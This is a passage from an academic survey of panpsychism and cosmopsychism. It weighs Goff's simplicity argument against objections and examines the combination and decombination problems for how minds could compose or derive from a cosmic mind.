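4. The simplest hypothesis that fits what we know is that other matter has an experiential nature too.
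5. So, other things being equal, we should prefer that hypothesis.

The second step assumes that dualism is false. If experiences belonged to souls, they would reveal nothing about what brains are made of.

In *The Silence of Physics*, Dainton (2021) quotes Goff's image for the argument. Physics gives us a black-and-white picture of the world, and we know that brains are coloured in with consciousness. Goff writes that the sensible option is to "colour in the rest of the world with the same ...".

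Simplicity matters a lot to Goff because he rejects Galen Strawson's more ambitious argument that experience can't emerge from anything wholly non-experiential. Goff objects that panpsychists can't yet explain how particle minds would produce a human mind either, so they have no obvious advantage in explaining human consciousness.

Even if all five steps are right, they may not make panpsychism likely. Suppose we give a 20% probability to the hypothesis that matter outside brains is experiential, and 10% to each of eight other hypotheses about its nature. The first would be the most probable hypothesis but would still have an 80% chance of being wrong. Dainton quotes Bertrand Russell, whose work inspired this approach, recommending "complete agnosticism" about everything in the physical world except its mathematical properties.

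### Einstein and Lorentz

Goff (2017), in *Panpsychism is crazy, but it's also most probably true*, defends using simplicity to choose between theories without an experiment, because scientists do this too. If two theories fit every observation, but one has four fundamental forces and the other has fifteen, scientists prefer the one with four. His historical example is Einstein's special relativity, which replaced an earlier theory by Hendrik Lorentz that made the same predictions.

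Lorentz believed in an ether, a medium at rest that fills space. In his theory, objects moving through the ether shrink in the direction of motion and clocks moving through it slow down, so no experiment can show whether anything is at rest in it. Einstein derived the same predictions without assuming a state of absolute rest.

This supports two of Goff's claims. Scientists do choose between theories that no experiment can distinguish, and they will give up common sense to do so. They rejected Lorentz's theory even though it kept the everyday idea of a single time for everyone.

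Panpsychism's resemblance to Einstein's theory is much less clear. Einstein made physics simpler by removing something undetectable, whereas panpsychists add something undetectable to all matter. By this standard, the closest counterpart to Einstein would be someone who removes quiddities altogether.

Goff would reply that matter must have some intrinsic nature, so the choice is only between one kind and several. If so, the comparison with four forces and fifteen fits better. But each of the four forces helps to explain something physicists observe, whereas a rock's experience explains nothing anyone has observed about rocks.

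Goff offered a different comparison in discussion with Henry Taylor, the philosopher who has written the most detailed reply to the simplicity argument. Goff suggested that, since we would reject a theory on which gravity failed in one region of the universe, perhaps we should also reject one on which experience occurs only in brains. Taylor (2018), in *Is Panpsychism Simple?*, answers that we have independent support for a theory on which everything with mass gravitates, but not for one on which everything with mass has experiences.

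### Whether brains are a fair sample

One objection to generalising from brains is that they look like an unusual kind of matter. Thomas Nagel's well-known reply, which Dainton examines at length, is that only the arrangement of a brain is unusual. Its ingredients are so ordinary that one could build a human body out of books, bricks or peanut butter, given a way to rearrange their smallest parts. If a particle had an experiential nature only while it was in a brain, its nature would somehow have to change as it entered and left, and the laws of nature would be more complicated.

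Dainton thinks this would work if there were only one kind of atom, as some ancient atomists may have thought. But the Standard Model of particle physics has 17 kinds of fundamental particle, counting each antiparticle with its partner. Brains consist of five of them: electrons, up quarks, down quarks, gluons and photons. Neutrinos stream through our bodies but apparently play no significant part in what our neurons do. So even if every electron is conscious, it doesn't follow that neutrinos are.

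A panpsychist can reply that all particles have a lot in common, since they exist in space and time, carry energy and obey laws. Dainton grants that this has some force. But if a particle's nature determines its behaviour, as Strawson thinks, then differences in behaviour are also evidence of differences in nature, and some differences in behaviour are enormous. Any number of photons can share a quantum state, while no two electrons can. The strong force that binds quarks is about 6 × 10³⁹ times stronger than gravity.

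Goff avoids this problem because he thinks the same nature could have gone with quite different behaviour. But this view also weakens the panpsychist's reply, because similar behaviour would no longer be evidence of a similar nature.

The known sample may be even smaller than Dainton suggests. Goff uses the cerebellum as an example of something that must have an intrinsic nature. It contains most of the brain's neurons, yet a few people have been born without one and are plainly conscious. A panpsychist can say that the cerebellum has experiences that don't belong to the person, but that would be a further application of the theory, not something we know from introspection.

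Cosmopsychists can answer some of this. In Goff's version, fields that extend throughout the universe are properties of one conscious cosmos, so the electron field in a brain is the same field as the one in a star. But the neutrino field is a different field and could still have a different nature.

Taylor objects to inferring that a person's constituents are conscious because the person is. Cosmopsychists have to reason in the opposite direction, from a conscious part to a conscious whole, which is no safer. A lake with one warm patch needn't be warm as a whole. A monist could reply that a brain gets its nature from the universe, so the universe must already have had experience, but this assumes that experience can't derive from anything non-experiential. That assumption is close to the argument of Strawson's that Goff rejects.

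### The cost of explaining human minds

Taylor's main objection is that panpsychists call their theory simple before using it to explain human minds, which they can do only by adding to it.

Taylor compares panpsychism with panprotopsychism, the view that the quiddities produce experience when combined in the right way but aren't experiences themselves. Goff criticises panprotopsychists for positing properties whose nature nobody knows. But to explain how simple minds could make up complex ones, he proposes that the basic property of matter is "consciousness+", which combines consciousness with another aspect whose nature is also unknown.

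Taylor measures simplicity by the number of kinds, the number of instances, and the number of additions made only to save a theory from objections. Goff's theory has an unknown "+" aspect for every unknown property in panprotopsychism, so the two are equal in that respect. But Goff's theory also includes the experiences of particles. These add an immense number of instances, as well as new kinds of experience, since an electron's would presumably be unlike any of ours. His theory also needs a relation of "being an aspect of", which panprotopsychism does not. Goff's alternative proposal gives spatial relations a hidden nature and does not need the "+", but Taylor thinks the comparison has much the same result.

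Goff has two replies. One is that his theory is more continuous, because it posits the same sort of nature everywhere, while panprotopsychists posit one sort in brains and another outside them. Taylor responds that continuity isn't a virtue in itself, since physicists have found great differences between small things and large ones. This may be a little strict, since we reasonably expect the unseen side of a mountain to be rock. But we expect that because we have seen the far sides of many mountains, and nobody has ever checked a guess about the experience of matter outside a brain.

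Goff also replies that his theory gives us partial knowledge of every material property, whereas panprotopsychism gives us none. Taylor compares this to guessing that a closed box contains a ball, on the grounds that we would then know something about its contents. We would know this only if the guess were true, so the prospect of knowing it is no reason to make the guess.

Taylor was writing about conscious particles, and the complaint about the number of instances has much less force against a cosmopsychist, who adds one cosmic experience instead of one for every particle. The other complaints still apply, because nobody knows what the cosmic experience would be like, and Goff's cosmopsychism has also included something hidden alongside consciousness.

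### Doing without hidden qualities

If simplicity is the goal, structuralists seem to do better than any panpsychist, since they think there is nothing to an electron beyond its structure and behaviour.

Goff answered a version of this objection in the comments below the Oxford University Press article. He relies on the regress argument about dispositions. He also thinks that consciousness is itself an intrinsic nature, so brains have an intrinsic nature, and that it would be "very inelegant and un-parsimonious" if they were the only physical things that did.

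The second answer is more interesting because it doesn't depend on what physics leaves out. But Dainton describes a view that neither answer seems to rule out, on which some particles have an intrinsic nature, experiential or otherwise, and the rest consist only of their dispositions. Russell joked that if everything were merely a law about other things, all the things in the world would be "each other's washing". Dainton's view avoids this problem because the particles without an intrinsic nature can be defined by how they interact with those that have one. The view is less uniform than panpsychism, but it posits fewer hidden natures.

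Monists, who believe in a single fundamental universe, can hold a similar view. If one thing can vary from place to place, as Schaffer's tablecloth does, the universe could have an experiential nature only where there are brains. This view would need a rule for where experience stops, but it would fit everything known about consciousness, and hardly anyone would call such a universe conscious.

### One subject or 10⁸⁰

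A cosmopsychist can claim the clear advantage of positing only one fundamental subject of experience, whereas a micropsychist who holds that every particle is conscious posits about 10⁸⁰.

The idealist Bernardo Kastrup gives a reason not to start with the 10⁸⁰ particles. In *The Universe in Consciousness* (2018), he argues that matter's division into particles doesn't show that experience comes in equally small pieces. He compares particles to the pixels of a television picture. Particles are the smallest elements of what people perceive, but a pixelated picture of a woman doesn't show that the woman consists of pixels.

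Philosophers disagree about whether a theory is simpler if it posits fewer things of the same kind. David Lewis thought that only the number of kinds counts, in which case 10⁸⁰ electrons are no worse than one. Daniel Nolan disagreed, using the example of beta decay, in which some of an atomic nucleus's energy seems to go missing. In 1930 Wolfgang Pauli suggested that an unseen particle carries it off. A million unseen particles, each with a millionth of the energy, would have explained the loss equally well, but proposing them would have been odd, so numbers seem to matter at least a little.

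Which things we count also matters. *Measuring Ontological Simplicity* (2024) distinguishes the two usual approaches, counting everything a theory posits and counting only what it takes to be fundamental, and proposes an alternative to both. If we count everything, cosmopsychists and micropsychists have all the human and animal minds that a physicalist has, plus some extra ones. If we count only fundamental things, the cosmopsychist's total is one, but a physicalist can also be a priority monist and get the same total. The low total comes from monism, and supposing that the universe is conscious doesn't reduce it further.

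Treating the universe as one thing also doesn't make it easier to describe. Take ten electrons and consider only their spins. If none is entangled, each has a definite direction of spin, which takes two numbers to specify, so 20 numbers are enough. The general state of all ten together assigns a complex number to each of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible measurement results. That makes 2,048 real numbers, two of which are redundant, leaving 2,046. The cosmopsychist therefore replaces many simple subjects with one very complicated subject, and since a micropsychist who accepts entanglement needs the same 2,046 numbers, neither view gives a shorter description.

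There may be another reason to prefer fewer subjects. Zvi Herzig, a reader of Goff's article, objected that if consciousness is everywhere, it is odd that the only experience we can access belongs to a living thing. Goff replied that he didn't see the problem, since living things are part of "everywhere". Herzig's point may be that a subject picked at random from 10⁸⁰ subjects would almost certainly be a particle. This would count against micropsychism but not against a view with one extra subject. But the argument is weak, because only a subject capable of thought could wonder which subject it was.

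### A vast mind that nobody has observed

Cosmopsychists explain a few familiar minds by positing an enormous one that nobody has observed. All living human brains together weigh about 10¹⁰ kilograms, while the ordinary matter in the observable universe weighs something like 10⁵³ kilograms. If the universe is conscious throughout, human brains make up about one part in 10⁴³ of its conscious matter, and including the brains of other animals would hardly change that fraction.

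Defenders usually argue that on constitutive cosmopsychism human minds are nothing over and above the cosmic one, so the theory posits only one fundamental thing. This answers the objection that the theory has too many fundamental things, but not the objection that it posits experiences it doesn't need. Even if your toothache is an aspect of the universe's experience, what the universe feels in an empty region between galaxies plays no obvious part in explaining your toothache.

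Cosmopsychists could argue that matter needs this extra experience to have an intrinsic nature. But under monism that argument risks being trivial, because the universe's structure is already intrinsic. They could also argue that a uniform cosmos is simpler to describe than one with experience only in brains. That may be true, and it is probably the best argument from simplicity for their view. As before, the view makes the universe more uniform by adding more content to it.

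The defence also needs human minds to follow from the cosmic one without further laws. But Goff's hybrid view needs two kinds of law, one to determine where new subjects appear and another to determine which parts of the universe's experience they take over. In *How Exactly does Panpsychism Help Explain Consciousness?*, Goff considers the objection that if panpsychists need special laws, one could simply be a dualist, who also uses them but doesn't posit consciousness everywhere. He replies that dualists posit two fundamental kinds of property and panpsychists only one.

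### Whether it is one kind of property

That answer depends on whether Russellian panpsychism has only one kind of fundamental property. Hashemi (2024), in *How to Understand Russellian Panpsychism*, notes that even Chalmers allows that it may really be a form of property dualism. If mass and charge are structural, and experiences underlie them without reducing to them, there seem to be two kinds of fundamental property.

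Panpsychists can avoid this by saying that physical properties are nothing over and above experience, which makes the view a form of idealism. Or they can say, as Hashemi does, that the mental and the physical are two aspects of a single property. Hashemi prefers this second option because it keeps the view distinct from both dualism and idealism. But Taylor counts aspects against a theory. A theory with one kind of property and two kinds of aspect doesn't look much simpler than a theory with two kinds of property.

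Monism about the universe does not help here, because it limits the number of fundamental *things*, and one thing can have two kinds of property.

Kastrup argues for idealism on similar grounds, claiming that it is more parsimonious than physicalism, panpsychism or cosmopsychism. In his theory, only cosmic consciousness exists. Seen from outside, its thoughts appear as stars and stones, and the minds that have split off within it appear as living things.

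Whether Kastrup's idealism is simpler than cosmopsychism depends on the version of cosmopsychism. If the universe has fundamental physical properties, or a "+" that isn't mental, idealism posits fewer fundamental kinds. If everything rests on the universe's experience alone, cosmopsychism is already a form of idealism by Chalmers's definition, and Kastrup's view can be little simpler. Kastrup also has to explain why the cosmic mind's thoughts appear as matter that obeys such exact laws, while a physicalist can take those laws as basic.

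### Five theories on four measures

The scores below are rough and assume the constitutive forms of micropsychism and cosmopsychism, and the cosmic form of idealism. The columns shouldn't be added up, because nobody knows how to weigh, say, an extra law against an extra kind of property.

| Theory | Kinds of property | Fundamental things | Basic laws and principles | Content no evidence calls for |
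|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicalism | Good: physical properties only | Mixed: many particles, or one universe if the physicalist is a monist | Mixed: no special laws for minds, but a disputed link between brains and experience | Good: no experience beyond humans, animals and anything similar |
| Dualism | Poor: mental and physical properties are both basic | Mixed: property dualists add no new things, but others add a soul for each person | Poor: basic laws must link brains to experiences | Good: experience only where there is some sign of it |
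| Micropsychism | Mixed: one kind if physical properties are forms of experience, more with a "+" or separate aspects | Poor: about 10⁸⁰ subjects | Mixed: no laws linking matter to mind, but some principle for combining minds | Poor: experience in every particle |
| Cosmopsychism | Mixed: the same difficulty as micropsychism | Good: one universe, though any priority monist can say this | Mixed: some principle for getting many minds from one, and extra laws if that fails | Poor: experience throughout a universe that is almost entirely without brains |
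| Idealism | Good: mental properties only | Good: one cosmic mind | Mixed: some principle for separating minds, and an account of why thoughts appear as law-governed matter | Poor: a cosmic mind whose thoughts lie behind every star and stone |

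## Combining small minds and dividing a large one

Cosmopsychists accept a great deal of extra experience because they hope it will explain human minds. Many of them had first given up on building those minds from particles. William James described the difficulty in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), where he attacked what he called the "mind dust" theory. He imagined packing a hundred feelings together as closely as possible. Each would remain the feeling it was, "shut in its own skin, windowless", with no awareness of the others. If a consciousness of the whole group also appeared, it would be a hundred-and-first feeling, and nobody could have deduced it from the first hundred.

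According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these objections inspired what philosophers now call the combination problem. James eventually became a panpsychist anyway.

### Feelings and the subjects who have them

Coleman (2014), in *The Real Combination Problem*, notices that James's passage uses "feeling" to mean both a quality, such as redness or a chill, and a subject, someone who has experiences. Coleman thinks that qualities combine without much trouble. Red and blue paint make purple, and the flavours in a meal blend into an overall taste. Coleman thinks the real problem is how subjects could combine.

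Chalmers, by contrast, regards the problem about qualities as serious, along with separate problems about subjects and structure. The problem about subjects differs most from anything in ordinary physics. If you put ten one-kilogram stones in a bag, you have ten kilograms of stone, and you can't coherently imagine the ten stones without the total. But in an example of Goff's, which Wager discusses, ten particles each feel a slight pain, and it seems easy to imagine them without an eleventh subject who feels a severe pain.

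Goff's subject-summing argument generalises from cases like this. It can be set out as follows:

1. For any group of subjects, however they are arranged, we can conceive of them existing without any further subject.
2. If we can coherently conceive of this, it is possible.
3. If one set of facts grounds another, the first can't obtain without the second.
4. So no group of subjects grounds the existence of a further subject.

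In *Against Phenomenal Bonding*, Siddharth (2021) calls this an especially troubling part of the combination problem. Goff himself answered that some special relation might bond small subjects into a large one, but he admitted that neither physics nor introspection gives us a clear grasp of any such relation.

### Why one large subject looked like a better start

A cosmopsychist doesn't have to build a unified mind out of separate ones, because the universe's mind is unified from the outset. Goff's *Cosmopsychism, Micropsychism and the Grounding Relation* adds an argument about grounding. To say that there is a party is just to say that people are revelling. Similarly, a micropsychist would have to hold that to say "Bill is anxious" is just to say what the particles in Bill's brain feel. Goff finds this implausible, since people who ask how Bill feels want to know about Bill. The micropsychist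 can't treat Bill's mind as an aspect of a particle's mind either, but it could be an aspect of the universe's mind, and an aspect can be as real as the whole it belongs to. Goff allows that someone might develop an account of grounding that suits micropsychists better.

Nagasawa and Wager also suggested that priority monism could help explain how one mind gives rise to many. Schaffer had explained how one fundamental thing can have variety within it, as a polka-dotted tablecloth does, and they hoped the same explanation would apply to minds.

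Miller (2021), in *The Decombination Problem for Cosmopsychism is not the Heterogeneity Problem*, replies that the tablecloth's pattern of dots may be a good model of variety within one mind, but the cosmopsychist has to explain the separation between minds. Someone who eats a smoked salmon bagel while listening to the radio has two very different experiences, but there is also something it is like to have them together. If Zoë is looking at the stars in awe while David is hungry and waiting for a barbecue, there is nothing it is like to have her awe together with his hunger. A single mind can contain any amount of variety without containing a separation of this kind, and Miller argues that a mind divided in this way would be two minds.

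### Miller's decombination problem

Miller (2017), in *Can Subjects Be Proper Parts of Subjects?*, turns this difference into an argument against cosmopsychism. It uses two definitions:

- Some experiences are **unified** if there is something it is like to have them together.
- Some experiences are **bounded** if they are unified with one another and with no experience outside the group.

Miller assumes at first that a subject's experiences must be both unified and bounded. Suppose that the universe has a hundred experiences, E1 to E100, and that yours are E17, E18 and E19. If you are part of the cosmic subject, these three belong to it as well as to you. The universe's experiences are unified, so there is something it is like to have E19 together with E99. But yours are bounded, so E19 isn't unified with E99. This is a contradiction, so either your experiences aren't bounded and you aren't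 a subject, or the universe's experiences aren't unified and the universe isn't a subject.

Miller calls the difficulty of avoiding this result the "de-combination problem". The numbers and sizes don't matter. The same contradiction follows if the hundred experiences are yours and E17, E18 and E19 belong to an electron in your brain. Miller concludes that if panpsychists who start from particles can't solve the combination problem, cosmopsychists can't solve the de-combination problem either.

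According to Miller, James also saw this side of the problem. James called the breach between one mind and another perhaps the greatest in nature. He could conceive of only two kinds of break within a single mind, gaps in time and abrupt changes in quality. But cosmopsychism requires the universe's mind to contain the kind of break that James thought could occur only between minds.

### Red, Blue and the subject who sees both

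Coleman's colour case, which makes the clash easier to picture, starts from the idea that things survive when they combine. When hydrogen and oxygen form water, the atoms share electrons but still exist in the molecule, and removing one of them destroys the molecule. So if two subjects combine, both must survive in the result.

Suppose a subject called Red, who experiences only red, combines with another called Blue, who experiences only blue. If only one subject is left, at least one of the originals has gone, which Coleman describes as "a fight to the death". If only Red and Blue are left, they haven't formed anything. So there must be three subjects: Red, Blue and a larger one, whom Coleman calls Ub. Ub experiences both colours, perhaps as stripes or blended into purple.

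For Red's and Blue's points of view to be part of Ub's, Ub would need to experience red alone and, at the same moment, blue alone. But Ub experiences neither colour alone, because Ub sees them together. As Coleman puts it, "Experience excludes, as well as includes." Giving Ub two visual fields, one red and one blue, doesn't help. If Ub is aware of both fields, neither colour is alone, and if nobody is aware of both, there are two subjects again. Nor could Ub switch between the colours, since both points of view have to exist in Ub at the same time.

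Coleman adds a subtraction test. Suppose Red vanished but the redness in Ub's experience stayed. Ub wouldn't notice any change, whereas a water molecule can't lose a hydrogen atom and remain water. Coleman infers that Ub's experience contained redness but never Red's point of view. This test is less convincing than the main argument because it assumes the redness could stay when Red goes. Someone who thinks Red is nothing more than that experience of redness would reject that assumption.

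Coleman was arguing against micropsychists and assumed that people aren't splinters of a universe-sized subject. But his argument works equally well against the view that they are. If we look for Red, who sees only red, within the experience of Ub, who sees red and blue together, we find the redness but not the absence of blue, which was part of what made Red's point of view different from Ub's. Similarly, the universe's experience might contain the throb of your headache along with everything else, but you feel the headache on its own.

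How serious this is depends on whether the "only" in "only red" describes how Red's experience feels. Someone listening to a single note may feel nothing beyond the note, in which case the fact that they hear nothing else isn't part of what they feel. If Red's "only" is like this, Ub can have exactly the feeling of redness that Red has, without contradiction. Wager points out that Coleman's case needs the stronger claim that it feels a distinctive way for one's whole point of view to be red. Coleman doesn't seem to prove this. Coleman could answer that a feeling of redness inside Ub still isn't Red, but that replaces the charge of contradictory experiences with the complaint that nobody has explained why Ub's redness should also belong to someone else.

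### Shani's angles

Shani, himself a cosmopsychist, extended Coleman's reasoning to cosmopsychism. Wager quotes Shani's comparison of a perspective to an angle, with the conscious subject at the point where the two lines meet. Suppose one perspective covers 90 degrees and another covers 30 of those degrees. The other 60 degrees are visible only from the wide perspective. If looking from the wide perspective consists partly in looking from the narrow one, the same subject both sees and doesn't see those 60 degrees. Shani concludes that no perspective can strictly be part of another. In his own version of cosmopsychism, human perspectives therefore depend only partly on the cosmic one.

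A 30-degree angle can fit inside a 90-degree one without contradiction. The contradiction appears only if the wide perspective has to take on the narrow one's limits as well as its view. So, as in the colour case, Shani's version depends on whether a subject's limits are part of its experience or only a fact about where that experience stops.

### Wager's comparison of the two problems

Wager examines both problems and finds them "almost identical" because both require one subject to constitute another. The constituting subjects must survive, and the result must be a real subject rather than a mere collection of subjects or an arbitrary region of one. The original subjects must also explain the result. Together, these conditions require two perspectives to exist at once, one inside the other, with some experience belonging to both. This applies whether particles make up a person, as micropsychists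 hold, or a person derives from the universe, as cosmopsychists hold.

Wager isn't convinced that such an arrangement is impossible, and compares it to the contradictory beliefs people often hold and to an electron in a superposition of spin up and spin down, which physicists accept although it offends common sense.

Neither comparison settles much. A muddled person can believe both that it will rain and that it won't, but nobody can both believe that it will rain and *not* believe it. Coleman and Shani accuse their opponents of a contradiction of this second kind. Superposition does show that an apparent contradiction can come from a bad description. But physicists can describe superposition exactly and consistently, and nobody can do the same for a mind inside a mind.

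Wager thinks that perspectives within perspectives are better described as implausible, because our experience isn't what we would expect if either micropsychism or cosmopsychism were true. Wager argues this way against each view, but the objection looks stronger against micropsychism. Micropsychists believe that your mind contains billions of tiny perspectives, which you might expect to notice. Cosmopsychists instead place your perspective inside a larger mind, and it is much less clear what you should expect to notice about that mind.

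### Conceiving of the cosmic mind without yours

Even if there is no contradiction in one mind being part of another, it doesn't follow that the cosmic mind is enough to produce yours. Chalmers tests this with an argument modelled on the one about groups of subjects:

1. We can conceive of the cosmic subject, with all its experiences, without any other subject.
2. If so, it is possible for the cosmic subject to exist without any other subject.
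3. If that is possible, the cosmic subject doesn't ground human minds.

Many panpsychists argue against physicalism in the same way, starting from an unconscious duplicate of a human being. Someone who became a cosmopsychist because of that argument can't easily reject the second step here.

The first step seems plausible. If the universe's experience includes a throb exactly like your toothache, it doesn't seem to follow that anyone other than the universe feels it, let alone someone who feels it without also feeling what is happening in other galaxies. Chalmers supports this with an ordinary case. Your visual experiences are part of your total experience, but there doesn't seem to be a second subject in your head who has only the visual ones. If an aspect of your experience isn't a further subject, it is unclear why an aspect of the universe's experience should be one.

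A cosmopsychist might reply that nobody can fully conceive of the cosmic mind while leaving out your mind, because the cosmic mind already includes it. In the same way, nobody can conceive of seeing red while hearing a trumpet and leave out the red. But the red isn't a subject, so the comparison doesn't show that any aspect of the cosmic mind is one. A cosmopsychist who gives this reply is assuming what they have to show.

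A cosmopsychist could also appeal to Schaffer's claim that wholes always fix their parts. An exact duplicate of the universe would include a duplicate of you. But a physicalist can say this too, since the duplicate would include your brain and whatever goes with it. A cosmopsychist who wants to ground everything in cosmic experience has to show that duplicating that experience alone would be enough to duplicate you.

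It is hard to say whether this gap is wider or narrower than the physicalist's. It looks narrower in that the physicalist has to derive the feel of a toothache from structure, whereas the cosmopsychist starts with the feel and only has to explain why a limited subject has it. But the cosmopsychist is worse off in another way. Chalmers suggests that we understand experience well enough to see that one subject can't constitute a distinct one, but that we have no such insight into properties whose nature we don't know. A physicalist can therefore appeal to our ignorance about matter, while a cosmopsychist will find it harder to appeal to ignorance about experience, because the whole theory relies on how well we know it.

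### Whether introspection reveals too little

Goff makes a version of that claim anyway. In *Cosmopsychism, Micropsychism and the Grounding Relation*, he admits that we can't imagine one subject that includes another, but says we can't picture a four-dimensional object either, and we still take such objects to be coherent. He thinks introspection shows us only one aspect of a subject. Subjects cause things and, if they are material, take up space, yet nothing about the feel of an experience seems to require either. Goff uses this to support his idea of consciousness+, which has a further aspect we don't know. When we think we are conceiving of the cosmic mind without human minds, we may be conceiving of only the aspect we know. If we knew the rest, we might see that it guarantees human minds as well.

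This is a reasonable answer to the conceivability argument, which works only if we know what we are conceiving of. It has three drawbacks.

It doesn't answer Miller, Coleman or Shani. If a view implies that E19 both is and isn't unified with E99, learning more about subjects won't make the view true. At most, we might learn that an assumption behind the contradiction was wrong.

The cosmopsychist's rivals can give the same answer. A micropsychist can say that we don't know enough about particles to see how their minds combine, and a physicalist can say that we don't know enough about brains. If the cosmopsychist can appeal to ignorance, it is hard to see why they can't.

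Finally, it relies on the hidden part of consciousness+ for its explanation. Goff is "cautiously pessimistic" about whether anyone will ever know what that part is. He sees no reason to expect natural selection to have given us the ability to find out. He may be right, but this leaves cosmopsychists with only the hope of an explanation so far.

### Whether two subjects can share an experience

Other replies try to remove the contradiction directly. Miller suggests that experiences are never simply unified or not unified. They are unified *for* someone. In the example with a hundred experiences, the result looks like this:

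| Pair of experiences | Unified for the universe? | Unified for you? |
|---|---|---|
| E17 and E18 | Yes | Yes |
| E19 and E99 | Yes | No, because you don't have E99 |
| E98 and E99 | Yes | No, because you have neither |

The table is consistent, just as a chair can be to the left of one person and to the right of another. Miller denies that the change is ad hoc, because we already assume that unity is unity for a subject, and that you can't experience a link between two experiences if one of them isn't yours. The change also explains why you would never notice your place in the cosmic mind, since you would need to have E99 to feel its connection with E19.

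The solution requires you and the universe to have the very same experience, which many philosophers think is impossible because experiences are private. Luke Roelofs argues in *Combining Minds* that a weaker kind of privacy is enough, one that allows a composite subject to share the experiences of its parts. For example, Ub could share one experience with Red and another with Blue, even if Red and Blue shared none with each other. But Miller suspects that the table won't help philosophers like Galen Strawson, who think that a subject and its experience are the same thing, because E19 would then be a subject and couldn't belong to two.

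Sharing might also be difficult if the way an experience feels depends on what accompanies it. A red stripe could look different to someone who sees a blue one beside it. Ub's redness and Red's would then be different experiences, so the two subjects would not share one. This would be a problem for cosmopsychists, who tend to say that the whole of an experience comes before its parts. The more the whole shapes its parts, the harder it is for a part to be exactly what a smaller subject feels on its own.

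If experiences can be shared, Miller's table shows that the universe and you can both be subjects, but it doesn't explain why you are one. Its list of what is unified for you presupposes that there is someone for whom E17, E18 and E19 are unified and E99 is missing. Chalmers's argument applies here, because we can apparently conceive of the table without its last column.

A more drastic reply is that not every subject needs a unified and bounded mind. According to *Composite Subjectivity and Psychological Conflict*, a set of mental states can be unified enough to count as one subject while smaller, more tightly unified groups within it also count as subjects. Miller considers an extreme case, a "scattered" cosmic subject whose experiences fall into separate bounded groups, one for each person. There would be nothing it is like to have all these experiences together, so people would keep their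 boundaries without any clash.

Miller rejects the idea of a scattered cosmic subject because we can't imagine being one and because it leaves us unsure what a subject is. Cosmopsychists would also lose the unified mind that made starting with the universe attractive. A scattered cosmic subject is hard to distinguish from a collection of all the separate subjects.

Micropsychists can relax the rules in a less problematic way. They can hold that the person's mind is unified but deny that the particles' minds have boundaries, so that each particle's experience is unified with the others'. Miller notes that the objection about what we can imagine doesn't apply to this proposal. On this one point, it seems easier to start with small minds than with a large one.

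### Easier, harder or the same

Both views also have to explain why these subjects exist and no others. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ ways to select one or more of a hundred experiences. If you are the subject of E17, E18 and E19, why is nobody the subject of E17, E42 and E99? A cosmopsychist could say that every selection has its own subject, but then someone has your visual experiences and no others. Micropsychists face the same problem with groups of particles. Wager mentions an odd result: if every group counts, there are subjects almost exactly like you but with one particle out of place. Either side can say that only living organisms are subjects, but nothing in the idea of a conscious particle or a conscious universe leads us to expect this, so it would need its own explanation.

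Chalmers groups the two difficulties together as the "constitution problem" but thinks cosmopsychists have somewhat more promising ways to tackle it, especially the proposal that each of us is the cosmic subject, cut off from most of its experiences. That is an advantage only if the proposal can be made believable, and Chalmers accepts that it would mean we are almost completely wrong about our own minds.

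Cosmopsychists can account for the ingredients of human experience more easily than micropsychists can. The cosmic mind is already unified, and it may already contain every quality that people feel, so cosmopsychists don't have to explain how a severe pain could come from slight ones. But the main difficulty is to explain how one subject's experience could be enough for another subject to exist, and there the universe seems to have no clear advantage over an electron. A philosopher who rejects micropsychism because subjects can't combine should, on the same grounds, doubt that a subject can divide. Without a specific account of how a subject divides, the reason for preferring a conscious universe to conscious particles has to come from somewhere else, such as the disputed case for priority monism.

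## Proposed accounts of how individual minds derive from a cosmic mind

Several philosophers have tried to explain how one cosmic mind gives rise to many. IAI's *Panpsychism does not solve the hard problem of consciousness* lists individuation among the "new explanatory burdens" that arise once consciousness is taken to be the foundation of reality. The proposals can be tested against two everyday facts. Brains seem to mark off separate minds and tables don't, although both are equally parts of the universe. Experiences are also private, in that no other person can feel your headache. The accounts disagree about whether the universe can feel it.

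### A blueprint without the derivation

Nagasawa and Wager offer what they call a blueprint, in which one cosmic consciousness is basic and every other consciousness derives from it, much as Schaffer holds that every other concrete object derives from the cosmos. Because Schaffer's monism covers only concrete objects, such as planets and pebbles, and an experience isn't one, Nagasawa and Wager treat the two views as independent. The argument from entanglement therefore doesn't directly support their view, and someone who rejects that argument can still accept the view.

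They also leave open what the cosmic consciousness is like. It might share everyone's experiences, as some believers in a conscious God suppose. Or it might be only protophenomenal, with no experience of its own. In that case the universe wouldn't be conscious, and we would have to ask how experience comes from something that has none.

So the blueprint doesn't settle whether the universe feels your headache or why tables lack minds. Wager calls the missing step the "derivation problem" and accepts that it is serious. One of Wager's later suggestions is to use binocular vision, in which two eyes contribute to a single view, as a model for two simultaneous perspectives. The comparison may make it easier to picture two views at once, but an eye, unlike an individual mind, isn't a subject of experience.

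An unfinished theory can still be worth pursuing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends panpsychists who can't yet explain combination by pointing out that modern genetics came many decades after Darwin's theory of natural selection. This defence is weaker for cosmopsychists, because Darwin already had evidence from fossils and the distribution of species, while they were counting on the explanation of human minds to be their main evidence.

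### A mind as an aspect of a larger mind

Goff described the derivation in more detail in his first account. In the 2017 chapter *A Conscious Universe*, he argued on empirical grounds against emergentism, the view that human minds are something new that appears when matter reaches the right state. He concluded that only cosmopsychism could avoid emergentism and still account for subjects.

On this account, the universe and its partly hidden property, consciousness+, are basic, and a human mind is an aspect of the universe's mind. *Cosmopsychism, Micropsychism and the Grounding Relation* gives two models of an aspect besides the red patch in someone's total experience. The first is the redness of a ball. If we start with a ball and a separate redness, we need something to join them, then something to join that to the ball, and so on without end. This regress doesn't arise if we start with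 a red ball, because its redness is already an aspect of it. The second model is a region of space, which we can think of as an aspect of space as a whole instead of as one of its building blocks.

The red patch, the redness and the region all lack a point of view. The models also apply too widely. On Goff's view, everything is an aspect of the conscious universe, including tables and the left halves of brains, so something else has to make certain aspects into subjects. The only candidate Goff offers is the unknown part of consciousness+.

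On Goff's view, your headache is private from your neighbour, whose mind is a different aspect of the universe, but the universe itself has your headache and everyone else's. Miri Albahari objected that the universe would also have everyone's thoughts, and so would contradict itself whenever two people disagreed. Perhaps a mind can contain a thought without believing it, as a novelist's mind contains the opinions of a character, but Goff would then have to explain why a thought that is a belief in your mind is not a belief in the universe's.

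### Experience that changes owners

Goff later gave up the idea that human subjects are nothing over and above the cosmic one, because of a dilemma he presents in *How Exactly does Panpsychism Help Explain Consciousness?*. If the universe's experience alone is supposed to suffice for yours, the conceivability argument suggests an explanatory gap. If special laws produce your experience as something new, the gap closes, but your experience seems to have no causal role, as on dualism.

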